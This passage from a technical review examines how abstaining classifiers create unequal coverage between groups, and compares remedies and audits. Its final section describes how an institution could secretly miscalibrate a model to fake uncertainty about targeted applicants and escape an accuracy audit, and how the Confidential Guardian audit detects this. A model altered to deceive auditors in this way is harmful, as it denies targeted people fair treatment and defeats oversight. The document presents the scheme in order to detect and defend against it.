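There were some exceptions at very low coverage. In two MultiNLI groups, accuracy dropped when overall coverage was about 20% and the classifier accepted fewer than 1% of the cases in those groups. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident predictions and found that 17 of them were mislabeled in the dataset, so labeling errors explain part of the apparent drop.

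Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, though not for the cases it is later used on. Those labels may be missing because a clinic didn't record skin tone, or because nobody knew in advance that chest tubes were a misleading clue. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* leaves open whether unequal coverage is itself unfair.

### Equal coverage at every threshold

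Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measure the coverage gap as overall coverage minus the coverage of the group that receives the fewest predictions. In the example with groups A and B, overall coverage is 43% and group B's is 33%, so the gap is about ten percentage points.

They prove that this gap is zero at every threshold if and only if the confidence score is independent of the group. Overall coverage is a weighted average of the groups' coverages, so it equals the lowest group's coverage only if all groups have the same coverage. If this holds at every threshold, every group has the same distribution of scores. Groups with different distributions can still have equal coverage at a particular threshold.

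Equal coverage at every threshold can conflict with calibration. If confidence is calibrated within each group, the classifier's average confidence on a group equals its accuracy on that group when it never abstains. Groups with different accuracies then have different average confidence, so their coverage must differ at some threshold. Both properties can hold only if the classifier is equally accurate for all groups.

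Sahoo and colleagues also show how the ranking of cases determines the average shortfall. If a group makes up a share π of all cases, and A is the probability that a random member has a higher score than a random non-member, then averaged over all levels of overall coverage the group's coverage is lower by

(1 − π)(½ − A).

For a group with 10% of the cases and A = 0.3, the average shortfall is 18 percentage points.

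### Measured coverage gaps

Sahoo and colleagues tested three vision-language models without further training. These models classify a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions such as "a photo of a car". On Waterbirds, the groups are again combinations of bird type and background. On NICO++, a dataset covering 60 categories of objects and animals, the groups are six contexts, such as dim light, grass and water.

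The tests compared two confidence scores. One is the lead of the best-matching label over the runner-up. (Sahoo and colleagues call it the margin, but unlike the margin above, it doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right.) The other is the score of the best-matching label alone. They set each threshold for about 80% coverage, using separate images. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the lead and the second for the top score:

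| Data | Model | Coverage gap, points | Error among accepted images | Highest error in any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 → 4.2 | 9.8% → 12.2% | 28.1% → 26.1% |
| Waterbirds | LAION CLIP | 22.0 → 4.0 | 7.3% → 9.2% | 25.7% → 25.4% |
| Waterbirds | SigLIP | 15.6 → 6.2 | 1.5% → 3.0% | 5.3% → 7.1% |
| NICO++ | OpenAI CLIP | 6.1 → 6.4 | 6.6% → 10.9% | 11.3% → 16.7% |
| NICO++ | LAION CLIP | 7.3 → 4.7 | 5.2% → 9.3% | 8.8% → 15.4% |
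| NICO++ | SigLIP | 9.6 → 5.3 | 1.9% → 5.8% | 2.6% → 9.1% |

A classifier can have a low error rate and still have very uneven coverage. With the lead as the score, SigLIP was wrong on at most 5.3% of the accepted images in any Waterbirds group, but it labelled only 65% of the images in the group with the lowest coverage, compared with 80% overall.

Using the top score instead reduced the coverage gap on Waterbirds by more than half but added about two mistakes per 100 accepted images. On NICO++, it reduced the gap for two of the three models and left it about the same for the other. It also roughly doubled or tripled the error among accepted images for two models and raised it by about two thirds for the other, so neither score is better on both datasets.

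A smaller coverage gap isn't always an improvement, because adding random noise to the score also shrinks it. With a completely random score, every group has about the same coverage, but abstention is no more likely to remove mistakes than correct predictions. Sahoo and colleagues therefore mixed the top score with varying amounts of noise and checked whether any mixture did at least as well as the top score on its own on both coverage gap and error, and better on one. No mixture did for the three models on Waterbirds, but one did for OpenAI CLIP on NICO++.

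More accurate models don't reliably have smaller coverage gaps either. With a larger version of OpenAI CLIP, full-coverage accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.5% to 95.0%, but the coverage gap for the lead grew from 13.3 to 31.8 points. With a larger LAION model, the gap fell from 22.0 to 9.1 points.

To find out why the lead varies between groups, Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same birds onto different backgrounds. Switching between land and water changed the lead 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. The score therefore partly measures whether the bird matches its background. These experiments tested backgrounds and contexts, and Sahoo and colleagues caution that coverage for groups of people needs separate tests.

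### When a coverage gap harms people

A coverage gap has different effects depending on what happens after an abstention. In the example with groups A and B at t = 1, the share of people who receive a correct decision is:

| After an abstention | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention: the classifier labels every case | 84% | 40% |
| A person decides and is right 80% of the time in both groups | 88% | 64% |
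| A person decides and is right 80% of the time in A, 40% in B | 88% | 37% |
| Nobody decides | 50% | 11% |

When the person is equally good at judging both groups, the lower coverage helps group B because better decisions replace many bad predictions. The classifier would have been right on only 44% of the group B cases on which it abstains. The group is worse off if the person is right less often than that, or if a clinic leaves those cases unresolved.

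*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines these risks for loan applications and predictions of reoffending. If a lender has less data about a group, the model is often less certain about its members and sends more of them to manual review. These applicants then wait longer, and the outcome depends more on which loan officer they get. The officer also doesn't see the model's prediction, which can improve a close decision even when it is uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that when lenders overrule a model, most of their changes are no better than random or favour already advantaged groups.

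Sargeant and colleagues argue that such a rule could be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A lender could defend the rule as a proportionate way to reduce wrong decisions, but it would need evidence that abstention reduces them and a reason for rejecting less discriminatory alternatives, such as recalibrating the model. Another alternative is to show the officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones. Sargeant and colleagues consider this legally safer, but acknowledge that an officer might react to the flag by refusing a loan the model had favoured.

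An institution can also abuse abstention. Rabanser and Papernot warn of strategic abstention, in which an institution deliberately defers on people it would rather not serve and cites the model's uncertainty as the reason. Such effects can be hard to detect in small subgroups because fairness tests usually compare only broad groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) reports that confidence-based abstention falls disproportionately on these small subgroups.

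### When withholding predictions protects people

Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, defend withholding predictions from a whole group, which is an extreme coverage gap. Their main example is melanoma, which is much rarer in people with dark skin and can look different on them. Google published an algorithm for diagnosing 26 skin conditions, but only 46 of its 16,530 training samples came from people with the darkest of six skin types. Google used the algorithm in its DermAssist app after gathering more data.

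Public information doesn't show whether the app helps or harms people with dark skin. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that if it would do these patients more harm than good, releasing it to everyone would sacrifice their welfare to benefit others, while delaying it for everyone would lead to deaths among the patients it could help. In that case, they favour offering it for now only to the groups for which it works. They say the excluded patients should be told why, receive additional services and be a priority for new data collection.

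If the app is less accurate for people with dark skin but still benefits them, Vandersluis and Savulescu would offer it to everyone. It might benefit them if, for example, more false alarms led more people to see a specialist and get effective treatment. If the app is offered to everyone on this basis, users should know how accurate it is for their own group.

Excluding a group from the classifier can protect it better than abstaining on uncertain cases, as in group B. The classifier's confident predictions are least accurate in group B, and nobody reviews them. If a person who is right 80% of the time decided every case in that group, the share of correct decisions would rise from 64% to 80%. In group A, the same change would lower it from 88% to 80%.

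This argument holds only if the excluded group gets good care without the algorithm. If a clinic employs fewer dermatologists because the app handles most patients, the patients it excludes may wait longer than before. Vandersluis and Savulescu also acknowledge that data can be scarce because researchers made too little effort to reach a group. *Generalization*, a paper on AI for patients, raises a concern about repeatedly deferring people from marginalised groups, especially when the deferral reflects social categories instead of biological differences.

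## Unequal treatment in concept-based classifiers, and ways to reduce it

Joren and colleagues expect that abstention in conceptual safeguards, as in other selective classifiers, may widen gaps in coverage or accuracy between groups of people. They say the cause may be hard to find because it could lie in the concept annotations, the concepts themselves or interactions between them. They suggest that a suitable confirmation policy might reduce the gaps, but they report no results by group. A made-up example shows which gaps confirmation can close.

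### Two groups and one concept

Suppose a front-end model uses a single concept. It gives a 95% probability of melanoma if the concept is present and 5% if it is absent. At τ = 0.1, the selection gate predicts melanoma only when the label probability is above 90%.

In group A, the detector gives a lesion a 95% probability of having the concept. The label probability is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so the gate predicts melanoma. In group B, the detector gives a lesion a 75% probability. The label probability is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725, so the gate abstains. If all lesions in a group get the same probability, the classifier labels every lesion in group A and none in group B, although the detector is calibrated in both.

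Having a person check the concept closes this coverage gap. The label probability is then 95% or 5%, and the gate makes a prediction in either case. Predictions in group B are then right 95% of the time, more often than those in group A. But every patient in group B has to wait for this check, and gets no label if nobody has time to do it.

Now suppose the detector is overconfident in group B. It gives a probability of 95%, but only 75% of these lesions have the concept.

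| | Group A | Group B, detector unsure | Group B, detector overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's probability | 95% | 75% | 95% |
| Lesions that have the concept | 95% | 75% | 75% |
| Label probability | 90.5% | 72.5% | 90.5% |
| Gate | Predicts melanoma | Abstains | Predicts melanoma |
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 95% after confirmation | 72.5% |

With the overconfident detector, more than a quarter of the predictions in group B are wrong. No confirmation policy can correct them, because people check only abstentions. Someone who compared only coverage would prefer this detector, because its coverage is 100% for both groups.

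### Annotations, concepts and interactions

Each of the causes that Joren and colleagues list can produce such gaps, and confirmation affects each one differently.

Unequal treatment can start with the annotations. Suppose half of the lesions in group B have the concept, but annotators overlooked it in 30% of those. A detector that reproduces the annotations perfectly will mark the concept as absent in 65 of every 100 lesions, 15 of which have it. If group B is too small to affect the front-end model, the safeguard gives a 5% probability of melanoma for these 65 lesions, but the correct figure is 26%. Testing the detector against the same annotations would reveal no errors. Having a person confirm the concept wouldn't help either if that person overlooks it as often as the annotators did.

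A concept can also be stronger evidence of a diagnosis in one group than in another. Suppose 95% of lesions with the concept are melanomas in group A but only 70% in group B, where a harmless condition missing from the concept list often causes the same pattern. Confirming the concept can then do harm in group B. The gate abstains at first because the detector is unsure, but after a dermatologist correctly reports that the concept is present, the gate predicts melanoma with 95% confidence and is right only 70% of the time.

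Interactions between concepts can create a gap between groups even if the detector and the front-end model work equally well in both. Suppose the front-end model gives a 95% probability of melanoma if either of two concepts is present and 5% if neither is. The detector gives the first concept a probability of 75% in everyone. The second concept is clearly present in group A and clearly absent in group B. The probability of melanoma is then 95% in group A, where the first concept makes no difference, and 72.5% in group B, where the prediction depends entirely on the first concept. Confirming the first concept removes the gap.

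A designer can separate these causes with held-out cases whose diagnoses are known, by making three comparisons within each group:

- the original annotations with those of a second, independent panel, which tests the annotations;
- the detector's probabilities with the panel's annotations, which tests detection;
- the front-end model's output for the panel's concept values with the diagnoses, which tests whether the concepts mean the same in each group.

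If the groups differ in coverage but not in any of these comparisons, the coverage gap probably comes from which concepts occur together, or from dependence between concepts that the propagation formula leaves out.

### Calibration within each group

If the label probabilities are calibrated within each group, so that

Pr(y = 1 | ȳ = t, group = g) = t for every value t and group g,

then the proof of the selection gate's accuracy guarantee works for each group separately, and selective accuracy is at least 1 − τ in every group that receives predictions. The overconfident detector violates this condition in group B. The unsure detector satisfies it, yet leaves group B with no coverage, so calibration within groups doesn't ensure equal coverage.

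The guarantee also doesn't make accuracy equal across groups. At τ = 0.3, the gate would label both groups even with the unsure detector, and its predictions would be right 90.5% of the time in group A and 72.5% in group B. Both figures are above the required 70%, but a diagnosis of melanoma is less reliable for patients in group B. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) studies how to make decisions equally reliable across groups when the scores are already calibrated within each group. A single threshold typically can't do this, so its decision rules use group membership and may randomize some decisions.

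Calibration tests that pool all patients can miss a problem in a small group. Suppose the gate accepts 1,000 lesions with 90.5% confidence, and 100 of them come from group B, where the detector is overconfident. About 88.7% of all the predictions should be right. That shortfall of 1.8 percentage points is about two standard errors, which could easily be chance. In group B alone, the expected accuracy is 72.5%, and the shortfall is about six standard errors.

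Correcting the pooled probabilities can harm group A. A single calibration curve would lower the label probability to about 88.7% for everyone, and the gate would then abstain on both groups at τ = 0.1. A separate curve for each group would leave group A at 90.5% and lower group B to 72.5%. Group A would keep its predictions, and the gate would send group B's lesions to a person. To use separate curves, a clinic has to know each patient's group and have enough diagnosed cases from each group.

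Small groups make such comparisons unreliable. In a test set of 70 lesions, a group with a tenth of the cases has seven, so one lesion changes its coverage by 14 percentage points. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) warns that audits often mistake such noise for unfairness in small groups while missing real disparities in large ones. He recommends hypothesis tests that adapt to group size and indicate the smallest disparity the data could reveal.

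Checking concepts is an easier way to look for overconfidence, because a person can do it before the diagnosis is known. If a dermatologist checks 20 randomly chosen lesions from group B that the detector gave a 95% chance of having the concept, on average one should lack it with a calibrated detector, and five would with the overconfident detector. A calibrated detector would produce five or more errors only about 0.3% of the time. These checks would need a separate budget.

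### How a confirmation budget divides attention between groups

Joren and colleagues' selection algorithm chooses the checks with the highest gain and has no rule about groups. In the example with the unsure detector, group B gets all the checks because group A has no abstentions. When both groups have abstentions, small differences in gain can determine which group gets any checks.

Suppose a clinic has 100 lesions in each group and can make 100 checks. In group A, the detector gives the concept a probability of 80% and is calibrated. In group B, it gives 87%, but only 75% of the lesions have the concept. The label probabilities are 77% and 83%, so the gate abstains on all 200 lesions.

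| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain that the system computes | 0.130 | 0.092 |
| Gain with the correct concept probability | 0.130 | 0.152 |
| Checks that the algorithm assigns | 100 | 0 |
| Checks with correct probabilities | 0 | 100 |

The detector's overconfidence moves all of group B to the end of the queue. Correct probabilities would reverse the order and leave group A with no checks. In both cases, the probabilities set the order, without anyone deliberately choosing who deserves attention.

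A clinic could instead give each group its own budget and run the algorithm separately in each. With 50 checks per group and correct probabilities, the total gain would be 14.1 rather than 15.2, a loss of about 7%. The clinic would have to decide whether to equalise the number of checks or the coverage. If lesions in group B typically need two checks and those in group A need one, achieving equal coverage would require more checks for group B.

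Checking concepts can thus reduce disparities among abstentions, but errors in accepted predictions need other remedies. Researchers have proposed several remedies for classifiers that don't use concepts. We can only infer their effects in a conceptual safeguard from how they work.

### Training for sufficiency

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, change how the classifier learns. A neural network turns each input into a list of features and predicts the label from them. The features are sufficient if, among people with the same features, the label doesn't depend on the group. A network with sufficient features can produce scores that are calibrated within each group. As noted earlier, such calibration keeps a stricter threshold from lowering any group's accuracy. Lee and colleagues prove that it also keeps a stricter threshold from lowering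 precision, the share of positive predictions that are right.

To train for sufficiency, they minimise

prediction loss + λ · I(Y; D | Φ(X)),

where Y is the label, D the group and Φ(X) the features. The second term measures how much the group still reveals about the label once the features are known. It is hard to compute directly, so Lee and colleagues train a separate predictor for each group on the shared features. They then compare how well people's own group predictor and a randomly chosen one predict their labels. If the choice of predictor makes no difference, the group adds no information and the penalty is zero.

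They compared this with ordinary training and with group DRO, the worst-group training described earlier. They used three of the datasets from the study by Jones and colleagues, plus Adult, which contains US census records for predicting income. They removed all but 50 of the Adult examples with one combination of sex and income to create an imbalance. In the table, the precision gap is the area between the two groups' precision curves across all levels of coverage. Accuracy is the area under the overall accuracy-coverage curve.

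| Data | Precision gap: ordinary | Group DRO | Sufficiency | Accuracy: ordinary | Group DRO | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.021 | 0.931 | 0.911 | 0.887 |
| CelebA | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.852 | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| CivilComments | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.888 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| CheXpert-device | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.031 | 0.929 | 0.933 | 0.934 |

Sufficiency training gave the smallest precision gap on all four datasets. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced accuracy on Adult but not on the other three.

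A conceptual safeguard can't adopt this penalty as is, because its features are the concept estimates, and a detector that adjusted them to satisfy a penalty involving the label could reintroduce leakage. A designer can still test whether the true concepts are sufficient by checking whether lesions with the same concepts are melanomas equally often in each group. If they aren't, adding a concept that explains the difference would address the cause. Alternatively, a separate calibration curve for each group provides the calibrated scores that the proof requires, without retraining.

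Some concept models predict a number, such as the severity grade of a knee X-ray, instead of a class. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) extends the result to such predictions. If the features are sufficient, and the model predicts the average outcome and abstains where the outcome varies most, mean squared error falls in every group as coverage decreases.

### Setting coverage for each group

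Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, let the designer choose the coverage of each group. Their method minimises the error rate on accepted cases under two conditions:

- group s has coverage αₛ, which the designer sets;
- among people who receive a prediction, the share of positive predictions is the same in every group.

The best classifier under these conditions abstains when the label probability falls within an interval, as the selection gate does, but the interval's position and width differ between groups. The method finds these intervals for an existing classifier using unlabelled cases whose group is known. With two groups and 10,000 such cases from each, each group's coverage is provably within about 2.4 percentage points of its target, with 95% probability. This guarantee holds however inaccurate the classifier is, because coverage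 doesn't depend on the true labels.

Schreuder and Chzhen tested the method on Adult and on German, a dataset of 1,000 credit applicants. They grouped people by sex and set the same coverage for both groups, from 80% to 99%. On Adult, abstaining at a moderate rate was enough to match or exceed the original classifier's accuracy in both groups while meeting the conditions. On German, abstaining on 1% of cases preserved accuracy and brought the two groups' rates of positive predictions much closer together, though the results varied more because the dataset is small.

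The method needs only a label probability and a group for each input, so a designer could apply it directly to the output of a conceptual safeguard. A safeguard with few concepts may give many inputs the same probability, in which case the method adds a little random noise to break the ties. It missed its coverage targets for one type of classifier on the Adult dataset when this noise was left out. But the noise also means that two patients with identical concept estimates close to a threshold can be treated differently by chance.

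Equal coverage can conflict with the accuracy target. In the example with the unsure detector, the gate could equalize coverage only by labeling some of group B at 72.5% accuracy or by withholding predictions from group A. Only zero coverage in both groups would be equal and meet the 90% target. Confirmation avoids this choice by supplying more information about group B, but it takes a person's time.

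The condition on positive predictions is also questionable for diseases that are more common in one group. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) notes that sufficiency and equal rates of positive predictions can't both hold when the groups have different rates of positive labels. To see why, let w be the share of positive predictions. The share of positive labels is

w · Pr(y = 1 | ŷ = 1) + (1 − w) · Pr(y = 1 | ŷ = 0).

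If w is equal in both groups and each prediction is equally reliable in both, this sum is also equal. With abstention, this applies to the accepted cases, so both conditions could hold if the gate sent enough positive cases from the higher-risk group to a person. Without these referrals, forcing equal rates of melanoma predictions on groups with very different risks would produce false alarms in one group or missed cancers in the other.

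A designer can also set a lower coverage for a disadvantaged group so that people review more of its cases. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that this assumes the reviewers are accurate and fair.

### Rejecting predictions that look unfair

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) presents IFAC, which rejects predictions for apparent unfairness as well as for uncertainty. IFAC checks for unfairness in two steps, the first of which is to search the classifier's predictions for rules that treat a group differently from other people with the same relevant characteristics. In one example, the classifier predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree and 40% of other people with that degree. Because of this difference of 50 percentage points, IFAC marks the subgroup as at risk of discrimination.

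If a person belongs to such a subgroup, IFAC looks for the most similar people in the data, some from a favoured reference group, such as white men, and some from outside it. If the favourable outcome is much more common among the similar people from the reference group, IFAC treats the prediction as unfair. What it does next also depends on the classifier's confidence:

| | Confident | Not confident |
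|---|---|---|
| No sign of unfairness | Keep the prediction | Abstain |
| Signs of unfairness | Abstain | Reverse the prediction |

Lenders and colleagues report that IFAC reduces differences between groups in error rates and in the share of positive decisions among the cases it decides itself. The reviewer sees the rule and the comparison with similar people, and can judge whether the concern is justified. IFAC needs data on sensitive characteristics, and someone has to choose the reference group and decide which characteristics count as relevant.

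Reversing predictions doesn't suit a safeguard with an accuracy target. Lenders and colleagues reason that an unfair and uncertain prediction is probably wrong. But if a calibrated classifier is 60% sure of a prediction, the reversed prediction is right only 40% of the time. A conceptual safeguard could have a person check the concepts instead.

IFAC can reject confident predictions, which a safeguard never sends for confirmation. But it searches for unequal predictions, so it would miss the overconfident detector's errors when both groups receive the same prediction. Comparing people with identical concept estimates wouldn't help either, since the front-end model always gives them the same label. The search would be more useful if it compared cases using concept values recorded by people. If lesions with the same recorded concepts receive different predictions depending on skin tone, the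 detector is probably treating the groups differently.

### Showing uncertain predictions with a warning

Sargeant and colleagues use the term selective friction for flagging uncertain predictions instead of withholding them. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for one at 50%. A threshold of 0.47 corresponds to τ = 0.1. In group B, the unsure detector leads to an entropy of 0.85, which is above the threshold, so a dermatologist would see a flagged 72.5% probability of melanoma instead of no prediction. In group A, the entropy is 0.45, so the prediction is not flagged.

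This preserves information that abstention would withhold, but its effect on the quality of decisions is uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that people often follow incorrect recommendations, and that explanations make them more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is right. A list of concepts is a kind of explanation, so it could have the same effect. A clinic could reduce this risk by asking the dermatologist to check the concepts before seeing the label probability.

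Friction doesn't help with the overconfident detector, because the flag depends on the same label probability as the gate. Sargeant and colleagues assume the model is calibrated over the whole population but not necessarily within each group, so flags can be too frequent for one group and too rare for another.

They also point out that in lending and in predicting reoffending, the outcome hasn't happened yet when the decision is made, so nobody can check it. Abstention therefore passes the prediction to someone who may be no better at it. Concepts could help, because a loan officer can't know whether an applicant will default but can verify the applicant's employment. A safeguard could have the officer check employment, though the prediction would still depend on how well the concepts predict default.

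### Abstaining only when the evidence rules out both labels

Members of small groups often receive uncertain predictions because the training data contains few people like them. In the Adult dataset, 37% of non-white people share their combination of characteristics with at most 24 others, compared with 9% of white people. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello propose a classifier that doesn't abstain for this reason alone.

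The Fair Bayesian classifier considers every subgroup defined by any combination of recorded characteristics. If K of N people in a subgroup have a positive label, it estimates the true rate as (K + 1) / (N + 2). With no positives, the estimate is 20% for a subgroup of three people and about 1% for a subgroup of 100. The classifier must give identical people the same prediction, and its predictions for any subgroup must not contradict the evidence according to a statistical test. It abstains only when the evidence rules out both labels, as when 50 of 100 identical people are positive and either label would be wrong for half of them. When a subgroup is too small to rule out either label, the classifier relies on the broader subgroups its members belong to.

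O'Neill and Costello tested the classifier on the Adult dataset, a reoffending dataset and a bank marketing dataset. On the subgroups where it made predictions, it was more accurate than the standard classifiers on all three. Its predictions never contradicted the evidence in the training data, but it is designed to ensure this, so the result doesn't show how it performs on new people.

The method requires categorical data, such as a list of concept values, so it could replace the front-end model, with uncertainty propagation averaging over the lists as before. The main obstacle is the small amount of data. The 17 skin-lesion concepts have 131,072 possible combinations, but the dataset has only 616 images, so most combinations never occur. Even if every lesion with a given combination were a melanoma, the estimate above would exceed 90% only with at least nine such lesions. A gate with a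 90% threshold would abstain on rarer combinations, whereas the Fair Bayesian classifier would usually predict from broader subgroups. That gives small groups more coverage, but the predictions may be wrong if their lesions differ from those of the broader group. Where mistakes are dangerous, abstaining and asking a person may be safer.

### Detecting faked uncertainty

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) shows how an institution could fake the uncertainty that triggers the strategic abstention described earlier. A lender, for example, could alter its model to be less confident about applicants it wants to avoid. The model would then abstain on those applicants, and the lender would send them through a slow or demanding review. An audit that measures accuracy with abstention turned off would not detect the change, because the predicted labels stay the same.

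The alteration makes the model miscalibrated. For example, the model may be right about 90% of the targeted applicants but assign those predictions only 60% confidence. Confidential Guardian sorts predictions on a set of reference cases into bands by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each band. It raises an alarm if the difference in any band exceeds a limit that the auditor sets.

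The lender could still report false confidence values, and might refuse to hand over a valuable model for inspection. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, address both problems. The lender proves that the results come from the model it has committed to, and the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

Rabanser and colleagues altered models in this way and then measured the effects. Calibration errors in the table are in percentage points:

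| Data | Share targeted | Accuracy, before → after | Average calibration error, before → after | Error in the targeted confidence band | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8.4% | 85.0% → 84.9% | 1.1 → 2.3 | 9.2 | 0.73 seconds |
| Credit | 2.2% | 91.7% → 91.8% | 0.9 → 2.9 | 11.4 | 0.42 seconds |
| Faces | 22.9% | 56.9% → 57.0% | 6.7 → 17.3 | 32.9 | 333 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 84.0% → 83.9% | 6.6 → 18.2 | 58.5 | under 333 seconds |

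Accuracy hardly changed. On Adult, the average calibration error rose by only about one point, so an auditor has to check each confidence band separately. The proofs are practical for small models but slow for image models. At the listed speeds, 1,000 reference cases take about 12 minutes on Adult and almost four days on the face images.

The reference cases must include enough people from the targeted group, or the alteration goes unnoticed. A badly calibrated model that no one has altered can also trigger the alarm, so Rabanser and colleagues treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof of deceit. The same comparison would detect overconfidence. On reference cases from group B alone, the overconfident detector would produce a difference of 18 points.

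An auditor could apply the test to the label probabilities of a conceptual safeguard, and the concept layer would make some forms of deception easier to find. If the institution has lowered the detector's confidence in a concept, having a person confirm the concept undoes the effect, because the person's answer replaces the detector's probability. If the institution has altered the front-end model, an auditor with access to that model can list its output for every combination of concepts. This is practical for 17 concepts but not for 112.

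But an institution can keep a group waiting without falsifying anything. If it neglects to collect training data for the group, the detector's uncertainty will be real. The uncertain detector in the two-group example is calibrated and would pass the audit, even though group B gets no predictions. To find this kind of neglect, an auditor would have to compare coverage between groups and check a sample of the abstentions. If one quick check per case resolves most of them, the institution could have served the group by improving its detector or paying for the checks.
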